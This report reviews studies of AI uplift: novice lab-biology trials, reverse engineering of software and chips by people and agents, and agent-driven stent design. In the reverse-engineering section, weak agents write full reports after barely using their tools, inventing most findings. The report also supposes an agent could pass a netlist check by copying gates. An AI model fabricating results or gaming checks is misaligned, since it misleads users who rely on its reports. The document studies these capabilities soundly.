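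The team chose its main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Otherwise, a judge who expected AI to help might have judged borderline samples from the AI group more leniently. The participants inevitably knew which group they were in.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows the effect of AI access on this outcome and on each task.

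| Outcome | Difference in success rate, in points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Accurate use of a pipette | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
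| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes no effect. The strongest sign of an effect is in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant gap. That result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and they checked only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach.

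The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to eleven days. This average accounts for people who never finished, so it is more trustworthy than a comparison of finishers alone.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so a task with many successes can inform the estimate for a task with few. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Most of the successes came from pipetting and cell culture, so the estimate is a weaker guide to the harder tasks. The team also chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

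The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task, not to a whole project. Multiplying it across three tasks would give about 2.9, but the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks are probably not independent, and AI produced no visible gain in cloning.

AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so a lead at the start of a task carries through to the end. When each task was analysed separately, the probability that AI users were more likely to get further ranged from 81% to 96%. This resembles the RAND result, in which novices gained most on the first questions, and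 it is a little more convincing because it appeared in two such different kinds of work.

### A ten-person pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about one time in four.

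After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The published total for the control group is three, but the figures for each attempt add up to only two, with one success on the first and one on the second. Staff gave advice to people in both groups who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the effect of having a model.

On the first day, all five people with AI succeeded, as did four of the five without it. On the second day, three of five succeeded with AI and one of four without it. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. If AI made any difference, it was mainly on the second day, which a single pass or fail for the whole task would not have shown.

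For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a task into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. This is good advice because, in an ordinary sequence, a person who fails early provides no information about the later steps, and the people who remain are no longer a random half of the original sample.

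The paper also argues that formal significance tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. But these tests are designed to account for variation between people. Without one, a reader can't tell whether three successes with AI against one without it reflect the AI or luck. Taking more measurements also makes it more likely that a large gap will appear somewhere by chance. A trial can take detailed measurements and still use a formal test. Hong's team recorded progress step by step and tested a main outcome that it had fixed in advance.

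### What the trials rule out

A trial can fail to find a statistically significant effect even when one exists. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but only about 6% did so overall. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

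However, the trial's data are hard to reconcile with a true gain of more than about 7 percentage points in completing the core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters in a companion survey had predicted a gain of 15 points, from 12% without AI to 27% with it, which was too high. Benchmark forecasts, by contrast, tend to be too low. The survey is one of the few forecasts of uplift itself that anyone has checked against people's actual performance.

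The trial rules out a gain of 15 percentage points, but it doesn't rule out AI more than doubling a small chance of success, which would still matter if many people tried.

The results for RAND's harder attack chains are less informative because almost nobody in either group finished. They show only that the AI of the time did not make these tasks easy for these participants in eight hours. AI might have made a tiny chance of success several times larger without producing a visible difference between the groups.

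### Written tests and hands-on work

These small effects are surprising because models now answer written questions about laboratory work better than specialists. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests with more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, which would be about 61%. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, specialists scored 44% in biology and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which would be about 83%. By the middle of 2025, when Hong's participants were working, models had also begun to score higher than specialists on questions that included photographs.

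AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Hong's participants attempted broadly similar work by hand, and their odds of completing the core tasks were about 0.8 times as high with AI, although the data also fit ratios up to about 3. AI clearly helped novices write protocols, but there is no comparable evidence that it helped them complete laboratory work.

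AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, and participants were not assigned to use the model more or less, so keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. In Hong's trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, but this does not settle whether heavier use helps, because participants whose cells kept dying also had more to ask about.

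Part of the gap exists because test questions describe the problem clearly, whereas a novice looking at a cloudy dish may not know that anything is wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gave a similar reason for a new benchmark, arguing that tests built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work.

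Current models have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice couldn't supply the kind of hint that an experienced scientist might give without thinking.

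The test is small and comes from a company, Gamow Labs. It also treats the laboratory's own decision as the right answer, when another choice might have been just as good. Still, the result fits a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which working researchers reported using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory. Hall describes the study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

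### Why the gains were small

The usual explanation is tacit skill, know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the evidence supports this. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people needed to watch someone do the work.

But cell culture had the highest success rate of the core tasks in both groups and showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. If tacit skill were the whole explanation, AI should have helped least there, because cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Cloning showed no sign of a benefit, although much of its difficulty lies in analysis at a computer. Manual skill also cannot explain the RAND trial, where people did all the work on a keyboard.

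The models also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They looked at the point in the cloning task where participants had to choose which of the supplied materials to combine, before any hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached that point as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones.

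Based on people's last attempts, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had the wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on work was up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who make the right choice at the computer are probably also better than average at the bench.

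The reanalysis explains why many people with AI failed, but the internet group had to make the same choice without a model. Bad advice explains the lack of uplift only if it was no more useful than what the internet group found for themselves. Hong and colleagues' results fit this, since AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. AISI had also found that models of that period struggled to design this kind of DNA from start to finish, regardless of their scores on written questions.

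Novices can catch some errors more easily than others. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A novice can see that a button is missing, but can't easily tell whether an experiment failed because of bad advice or their own technique.

People may also have used the models badly. In Hong's trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs. Use over the eight weeks varied widely, from almost none to long exchanges of text. Four hours of training is not much, and someone who works with these systems every day would probably get more out of them. But participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, so most were at least trying. Over the weeks they came to see the models as less useful, while people in the internet group became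 more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Refusals can explain at most part of the RAND result. They delayed some participants and may have led a few to give up on a line of attack that would have worked. The laboratory trial ran with the safety classifiers switched off and still found no significant gain in its main outcome.

The main reason not to apply these results to the present is the age of the models. Both trials tested systems from 2025, and Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026 agents could solve each of RAND's challenges in under an hour with little human guidance. Those agents did the work themselves, whereas the chatbots in the trials advised a person, so the finding doesn't show how much a newer chatbot would have helped the same participants. But the failures on RAND's harder chains are a poor guide to what a novice can achieve now, because an agent can carry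 out the steps for them.

Better models should make less difference in the laboratory, where a person still has to do the handwork, but they could still make some. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people had chosen the right materials and method and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 in the AI group would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is roughly a third, compared with less than a fifth of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, covers only one task, and depends on an assumption about how well the weaker participants would have done the handwork. No randomised trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the estimate is untested.

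## Reverse engineering: people, people with AI, and AI alone

Reverse engineers work with programs that have lost most of what made them readable. A programmer might write a function (a named block of code that does one job) called celsius_to_fahrenheit. It multiplies a number by 1.8 and adds 32, and a comment explains why the display needs Fahrenheit. The names and comments usually disappear when a compiler translates the program into machine instructions, because the processor doesn't need them.

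A decompiler turns a program's machine instructions back into code that resembles the original. It can recover the arithmetic but not the meaning, so it might label a function FUN_00401a30 and show that it multiplies local_8 by 1.8 and adds 32. The analyst guesses that the function converts temperatures, checks whether the number comes from a sensor, and renames the function if it does. Every function that uses it then becomes a little easier to read. A large program takes hundreds of these guesses and checks, and one wrong guess can waste hours of an analyst's time.

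Novices had help with reverse engineering long before language models. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes a study of online discussions about Ghidra, a free decompiler, in the six months after its release. Among the 688 people involved, a small group of experienced users answered questions from the rest. AI's help to a novice should therefore be compared with what they could do using a good free tool and strangers' explanations of it.

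### People with and without a language model

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared people reverse engineering software with and without an AI model. The participants were 24 self-described experts, with six years of experience on average, and 24 self-described novices, with two. Each person studied two small programs: a server with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager. They had a model's help with one of the two, chosen at random. Everyone used IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, and nobody could run the programs. Participants could ask the model to summarize a function, suggest better names or list possible security weaknesses, or they could chat with it. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

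Participants then explained in writing how someone could read a protected file in each program. Two researchers marked each explanation out of 8 and agreed on 98% of the points. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the minutes spent.

Novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute when they had a model, a statistically significant gain of about 98% based on the unrounded rates. Experts' rate hardly changed. RAND tentatively reported a similar levelling of skill in its cyberattack trial, but the "novices" in this study were closer to junior analysts than to beginners, and all had used models for reverse engineering before.

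The paper also gives a higher figure of 0.06 for novices working unaided, which would make the gain much smaller. This figure is probably a mislabelled average, because the scores printed beside it equal the averages for all the explanations, with and without a model, and 0.06 is about halfway between 0.04 and 0.07.

A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the program. Someone who earns 3 points in 30 minutes has a higher rate (0.1 points per minute) than someone who earns 6 points in 90 minutes (0.067), but only the second person has worked out most of the program. The score matters more to anyone who needs a complete answer, whether to repair a program or to attack it.

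Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with a model and experts, and conclude that a model brings novices up to expert level. But a study with 24 people in each group can easily miss a real difference, and the experts may likewise have gained more than it could detect.

Models helped most with code that many programs share. On four functions that used standard algorithms, such as a common method of encoding data, experts with a model needed less than half the usual time. On two functions the researchers had specially designed, experts with a model took at least three times as long as those without one. Experts with a model seem to have spent the time they saved on familiar code puzzling over unfamiliar code, which may be why their overall rate barely changed.

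Wrong answers were most harmful when people asked a model to find security weaknesses. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory error in the server. In each case, a model had suggested the error, and the participant had spent more than three times as long as average on the function said to contain it. People who asked models to find weaknesses more often also tended to score lower, though some may have asked because they were already stuck.

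Models did not make mistakes more common overall. Twenty of the 96 explanations described something false, and half of those came from people working without a model. Models did change the kind of mistake people made, since only people with a model reported a weakness that wasn't there.

Participants recorded more names, comments and other notes when they had a model. The average rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Participants who wrote more of these notes themselves understood the program better, but the number of notes written by the model was not linked to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is part of understanding, because the analyst has to commit to a guess. But people may instead name more functions because they understand more of them.

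Experts rated several features as useful even though their performance barely changed, which suggests that practitioners are poor judges of how much these tools help. The same problem affects the survey that Basque and colleagues ran beforehand, which covered 153 people who already used models for reverse engineering. The survey shows that practitioners like the tools, since about 68% found models occasionally beneficial, 25% highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful.

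### Agents against the best people

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), led by Doria, a co-author of that study, tested AI agents working alone on the same two programs. It covered nine models, running each one five times on each program. The agents controlled IDA Pro through software and, like the people in the earlier study, could not run the programs. They received a description of the task but no advice on how to approach it. The marking scheme kept the earlier study's seven specific points but dropped the eighth, which was for a fully correct solution.

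For each program, Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 participants by understanding rate and used the top ten as the human standard. They then compared the agent with this group using a non-inferiority test, which avoids treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. The agent passes only if the data rule out, with 95% confidence, that its average score is one point or more below the top ten's average. It can therefore pass with a slightly lower score.

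| Average score out of 7 | Server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 |

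Only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with specialised servers can download it and run it where no provider can monitor its use. When Doria and colleagues averaged GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the group failed on the server program, with a D of −1.5. An average over "frontier models" can therefore hide that some of them already match the best people.

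About half of the 48 participants had help from a model on any given program, so the top ten probably include some who did. This makes the agents' results a little more impressive, although the models the participants used were from 2024.

Novices appear to gain much more from handing the whole task to a model than from using one as a chat assistant. In the earlier study, novices averaged 3.8 out of 8 points on the server and 2.5 on the file manager, and about half of those attempts involved a model. A novice who gave the job to GPT-5.5 Pro and submitted its report would have scored at least three points above the average on either program. The novice might not understand the report, which matters if the next step requires understanding it.

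The three successful agents were also fast, taking about 11 minutes per program. The top people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager, so the agents were 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast. These figures leave out the time needed to check the agent's report. If checking took 30 minutes, the overall speed-up would be about 1.9 times on the server and 1.1 times on the file manager. Someone in a hurry might skip the check, for instance an attacker who studies a software patch in order to attack machines that haven't installed it yet.

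Nobody appears to have tested people working with agents of this generation on these two programs, so we can't tell what a person would add. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, Zion Basque, who led the earlier study, describes his team's work at a hacking contest in 2026. Nobody on the team had a decompiler open, because their agents were using it. The people suggested approaches, rejected faulty results and repaired the agents' tools. They had to intervene more on the harder tasks, where some agents got stuck. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that a skilled person adds most where an agent alone would fail.

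### How agents search a program

Most functions pass part of their work to other functions, so a program forms a network of connections. People tend to follow those connections and keep returning to functions they have already seen. On the server, in a typical session by one of the top people, only 7% of moves were jumps to an unconnected part of the program, and 86% of the functions they opened were ones they had opened before.

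The three best agents jumped in 82% of moves, and only 8% of their views were return visits. In the file manager, agents also jumped more often than people (74% of moves against 31%) and made far fewer return visits (6% of views against 77%). Agents and people still viewed about the same share of each program.

Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach "greedy fetching". It probably works because an agent can keep everything it has read in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A person forgets what a function did and has to look again, or leaves a note. The best agents could also have renamed functions and added comments, but they never did in the sessions the team checked for this.

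### What the form of the code changes

In one experiment, whenever an agent asked for a function, the team returned the original source code instead of the decompiler's reconstruction. This restored the lost names and structure. Average scores across all nine models rose by 0.8 points on the server and 0.6 on the file manager. The three best agents understood the programs about as well as before, but the share of functions they viewed fell from 89% to 65% on the server and from 73% to 33% on the file manager. Agents therefore seem to fetch so many functions partly because the decompiled code is unclear.

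In another experiment, the models received the whole decompiled program at once and didn't have to operate any tools. With IDA Pro's version of the code, average scores rose by 2.1 points on the server and 0.8 on the file manager. The open-weight models gained most. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics processor, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 on the server with IDA Pro's code, and to 7.0 with code from Ghidra, the free decompiler. Both scores passed the test against the top ten people. No weaker model improved as much on the file manager.

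Gemma could evidently understand the server's code but could not gather it on its own. A test of a small model with a poor harness can therefore underestimate what a competent user could get from the model. This matters for risk because small open-weight models are the easiest to run privately.

The models did not improve overall when given the whole program as disassembly, a plain list of machine instructions. The decompiler is still important, and some of the success that people credit to AI is due to it.

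Weak agents also wrote reports that could easily fool a novice who couldn't have done the analysis. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made no more than two useful requests to IDA Pro and then wrote a full report, inventing most of what it described.

### Programs too large to read at once

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three best agents had plenty of room left in their windows on the two test programs. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3, for example, used no more than about 6%.

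Real programs can be far larger. Doria and colleagues collected 4,000 programs, divided equally between system files and popular applications on Windows and Linux, and ran them through IDA Pro. The decompiled code was too long for a million-token context window in 1.9% of Linux system files and 39.1% of Windows applications, with the other groups in between. Disassembly takes up about twice as much space, so it would exclude more programs. About two-thirds of Windows applications were too large for the smallest models, which have smaller context windows.

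An agent can still analyse a program that doesn't fit in its context window, but it has to decide what to read, what to discard and what to look at again. The agents in this study rarely went back to anything, so the tests provided little evidence of how well they would handle such a program. A model may also fail to understand a program that fits easily. The team left out programs that hide their real code inside a protective wrapper, some of which would be among the hardest to analyse.

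### How far two small programs generalise

The statistical tests in *Humans vs. Machines* apply only to the two programs it used. Repeating each program five times shows how consistent a model is on those two, but not how well it would do on others. A model that could handle only half of all small programs would still pass both about one time in four.

The marking scheme may also favour the models. Recognising standard algorithms earned three of the seven points for the server and two of the seven for the file manager, and the earlier study had found this to be a strength of language models. Both programs had only 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code, and neither had been deliberately scrambled to make it harder to read (obfuscated). The source code of both programs was public before some of the models finished training, so some may have seen it. Doria and colleagues call this an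 unresolved threat to their results.

Another model, GPT-5.1, marked the reports. It agreed with human markers on 94.5% of a sample of points, which implies an average of about 0.4 marking errors per seven-point report. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but if GPT-5.1 marked other models' writing slightly too generously, that could matter in a test with a margin of only one point.

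The team ran GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and newer models have since appeared. Both models still scored about as well as the top people, though they may have remembered some of the code. Memory seems unlikely to fully explain the results, because the three best agents had to gather the evidence with tools, and their sessions show that they did.

Results are mixed on private tasks and larger programs. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on unpublished tasks, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Success on the hardest group, which included working out undocumented protocols, rose from almost nothing in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. These tasks also required other skills, and the software around the models improved during the same period, so the figure doesn't measure reverse engineering alone.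 Quesma, a software company, hid backdoors (secret ways in) in real open-source programs and asked agents to find them in the compiled versions. The best model found 49%, and false alarms were common. Finding a backdoor hidden in a large program is evidently harder than explaining a small program that the agent can read in full.

### Rebuilding commercial software

*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a recent case involving much larger programs. Researchers at the security company Intezer used AI agents to write new source code for the workplace chat application Slack, Apple's file browser Finder, and a piece of malware from a family that other researchers attribute to the Turla hacking group. The agents worked from the finished programs and the makers' documentation. Intezer wanted code that people could read and maintain, and that behaved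 exactly like the original.

The most detailed figures are for the malware, which Intezer considered the hardest of the three. The agents produced about 3,100 lines of code. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions to functions in the compiled copy, which had 1,072, and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. That score measures how the programs are built, so Intezer also compared the behaviour of each rebuilt function with its original.

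Slack's program contained more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries. Its code was minified, which removes readable names and layout but leaves the code closer to source code than to machine instructions. Slack's servers aren't available to download, so the agents built a compatible one by observing the application's network traffic and reading the documentation. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add a feature that completes a user's sentences. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, including in how it handled files stored online.

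This is Intezer's own account of three programs it chose, with no control group. The company did not publish how long the work took or what it cost, so nobody can calculate a speed-up. Its researchers are also specialists who could set up the agents and recognise a bad result. Still, the case shows that agents can get useful results from programs much larger than the two in the matched comparison. It also shows that a program's size can exaggerate how hard it is to analyse, because an analyst who identifies a standard library doesn't need to reconstruct it.

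Hobbyists have seen a similar change. Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* reports that decomp.dev, a site where people tracked their progress in reconstructing the code of video games, is closing. Its administrator blamed users who copied unfinished projects and completed them quickly with AI. He described decompilation as mainly research, done to understand the games, and said the site had become a "hollow numbers game". Someone who only wants a working copy may not care whether anybody understands the code.

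### Chips

Chip designers write register-transfer level (RTL) descriptions, which look much like programs, with named signals and operations such as adding two numbers. Design software converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the chip's basic logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a physical layout. A reverse engineer works in the opposite direction. An addition that the designer wrote in one line may span many unnamed gates.

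Controlled studies of people doing reverse engineering are small, mainly because there are so few experts. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) instead used cybersecurity students, who were selected on their results in a long training phase with four practice tasks. The students analysed a netlist with a program called HAL, using a guide that contained useful pieces of code. Of 22 volunteers, five dropped out and three had incomplete data, which left 14. *REVERSIM* (2023) presents software for running controlled studies of this kind, along with interviews with 14 people in the field who had two to seven years' experience. Only two of them had analysed more than 50 systems.

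The human baseline therefore comes mostly from trained students, and it doesn't measure how quickly or how often a professional would succeed on a commercial chip. The baseline also has to include conventional software, since researchers were building tools to recover circuit structure automatically long before language models. *RTLREX* (2026), which uses a language model to recover RTL, cites many of these tools.

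AI agents have begun to do this work. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) tested them on hardware they had not designed. The agents wrote programs to extract a netlist from a chip's layout, and found and fixed errors in them. The researchers also obfuscated some circuits by rearranging them without changing what they did, and this did not slow the agents down. Intezer recommends obfuscation as a defence for software, but this result suggests that at least some kinds may not work against agents. The result doesn't cover methods that lock a circuit with a secret key.

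*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to catch an agent's mistakes automatically. The method divides a netlist into small sections and gives each one to an agent, which can be a small, cheap model, to rewrite as readable code. A separate tool then either proves that the code does the same thing as the gates or produces an example where the two differ. Other agents combine the sections that pass.

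An agent could cheat this test by copying the gates one by one, because an exact copy is always equivalent. The researchers therefore also measure how much shorter the recovered code is than the netlist. The two checks protect the user from confident but false reports like those the weaker software agents produced. They don't guarantee that a person can easily understand the code, since short code can still be obscure.

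No published study appears to have given AI agents the netlist task that the students attempted, so there is no measure of uplift for chips comparable to the one for software. *REVERSIM* is open source and already supports controlled studies, so giving its tasks to agents, and to people working with them, would be a practical way to measure that uplift.

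## Engineering design tested in simulators

For many engineered parts, designers first check a new design in simulation. They have only a list of requirements to work from, whereas a reverse engineer can check an explanation against the finished product.

AI agents can now propose a design, test it in a simulator and revise it repeatedly, as human engineers do. An engineer redesigning a metal bracket, for example, proposes a shape, draws it in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and runs a finite-element simulation, which divides the part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. If one corner is overstrained, she thickens it and runs the simulation again.

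A simulator's score is objective in that a design gets nearly the same score whoever proposed it, and a persuasive explanation can't raise that score. But people still choose the loads, the material and the success metric, and a design can do well on that metric while getting worse in ways nobody measured.

### A stent redesigned in fifteen simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (November 2026), Starostina, Hermann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to improve. A stent is a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A balloon expands it inside the vessel, bending its zigzag struts at the corners, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves over time, but it is less ductile than the metals in permanent stents, so badly strained crowns may be damaged as the stent opens. The agent had to lower the strain, but its design could not be narrower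 when expanded, use more metal or shorten more as it opened.

The agent worked without human intervention during the run. It wrote a short file of dimensions for each design, and software checked whether the stent could be built. This check didn't count against the agent's budget. The agent then submitted up to three designs at a time, with its reasons and predictions, and the software built each one in CAD and simulated it. Each simulation took about two hours. The agent then received the strain in every crown and could write its own programs to study the full results.

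The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 crowns, a level that only six crowns exceed. It fell 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, within a limit of 15 simulations, including one of the original stent. The model calls cost $19.44. To see how much a score could move by chance, the team rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner. No score changed by more than 0.003, and the improvement was about 17 times that amount.

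Three quarters of the gain came from the agent's first three designs, which tried different ideas. One had longer straight sections between the crowns, which cut the strain by 15% but left the stent too narrow. Another had wider crown tips and shorter straight sections, which made the strain worse. The third reshaped the edges of every crown and altered the links between rings, which cut the strain by 24%. This stent shortened more than the agent's instructions allowed, but the excess was within the team's margin for random variation between rebuilds. The agent spent the rest of its budget refining this third idea, and its best design met every limit.

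The CAD model had about 1,650 adjustable values because each crown could have its own shape. From the third design on, the agent set about 800 to 1,200 of them. However, most of its designs repeated only two or three crown shapes around the stent. Such a design can be described with 27 to 40 values, so the agent made far fewer separate decisions than the figure of 1,650 suggests. Still, deciding which crowns should share a shape is skilled work that an engineer normally does before handing a problem to an optimiser.

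The $19 also leaves out most of the cost of the work. In earlier pilot sessions, which used about $29 of model calls, the agent listed design changes that the CAD controls didn't allow, and the researchers extended the controls to allow them. The final run started with the extended controls but without any results from those sessions. People also had to write the CAD code, the simulation and the scoring rules, and a different part would need new ones.

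### Whether the agent used the results

A model trained on a lot of text about stents might propose a good design without learning anything from the simulations. To test this, Starostina's team replayed part of the run and then let the agent continue, sometimes from the real results and sometimes from results shuffled between similar crowns. The shuffled results looked plausible but showed the worst strains in the wrong places.

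The agent's predictions depended on the numbers it received. After the first round, it made 18 predictions about which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. When it was given shuffled results, 14 of the 18 named one of the five crowns falsely shown as most strained, and only one named a crown that was really among the five most strained. When it was given the real results, 12 of the 18 named one of the real five.

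The effect on the designs was less clear. When the team restarted the run just before the best design, both continuations with real results aimed changes at the most strained crowns, and neither continuation with shuffled results did. But with shuffled results, the agent made its main reinforcement by changing dimensions shared by the whole stent, not by targeting the crowns falsely shown as worst. With only two continuations of each kind, this is suggestive evidence that the agent used its data to correct individual crowns.

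The model's first idea came mostly from prior knowledge. In a pilot session, the model proposed uniform struts without the narrowed tips. It proposed the same kind of change, about half as large, when the team withheld the results for individual crowns. When the team kept the numbers but removed every description of the physics, the model moved a link away from a crown next to a point where the simulation holds the stent still. Holding the stent there creates artificial strain, so the model was responding to an artifact of the simulation. The strain score didn't improve, and the stent shortened 66% more.

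### Comparison with conventional optimisers

Engineers already have software that improves designs automatically. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, adjusts a part's surface in small steps after each simulation. It started from the original stent and had the same limit of 15 simulations. By its third simulation it had lowered the strain score by 10%, and the score then stopped improving.

Tosca minimised a different quantity, the peak stress on the surfaces it was allowed to move. That stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in places Tosca couldn't change. Its set-up also left out two of the limits that the agent had to respect. Starostina and colleagues tried two set-ups closer to the real goal, but neither beat the original design, and they accept that an expert might get a better result from Tosca. The comparison is therefore between an agent and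 an optimiser on standard settings, with no engineer choosing the starting point or adjusting the settings during the run.

The starting point mattered a lot. When Tosca started from the uniform struts that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single reply, it reached a score 20% below the original. An engineer might also have thought of using uniform struts.

The team also tried two simpler problems. One was Tosca's own example, which is to reduce the peak stress at the edge of a hole in a plate. The other was a single crown with four adjustable values. Both were simple enough for Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new design using a statistical model of the scores so far.

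| Problem | Values that could change | New designs allowed | Improvement by language models | Improvement by Tosca | Improvement by Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | 14 | 32% | 10% | Not compared |
| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | 14 | 27–47% | 36% | 27%, using two values |
| Single crown | 4 | 12 | 10–22% | Not compared | 9–15% |

On the plate, four language models ran three times each, and nine of the 12 runs beat Tosca. On the crown, the median result for Bayesian optimisation was 10%. The team had set a standard in advance that a model should beat this median in two of its three sessions, and only Kimi K3.1 Pro met it. The best sessions of four models still beat the best Bayesian run.

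The range for language models on the crown covers only the nine sessions that used all 12 simulations. Ten others stopped early, mostly because they reached the spending limit, and improved the design by 6% at most. The results also depend on letting designs exceed the design limits slightly. Without that tolerance, three of the five Bayesian runs and four of the nine complete model sessions found no improvement. Kimi's best design still lowered the strain by 19%, compared with 5% for the best conventional result. Classical optimisers catch up with a typical agent when there are few values to search, but they did not match the best agent sessions.

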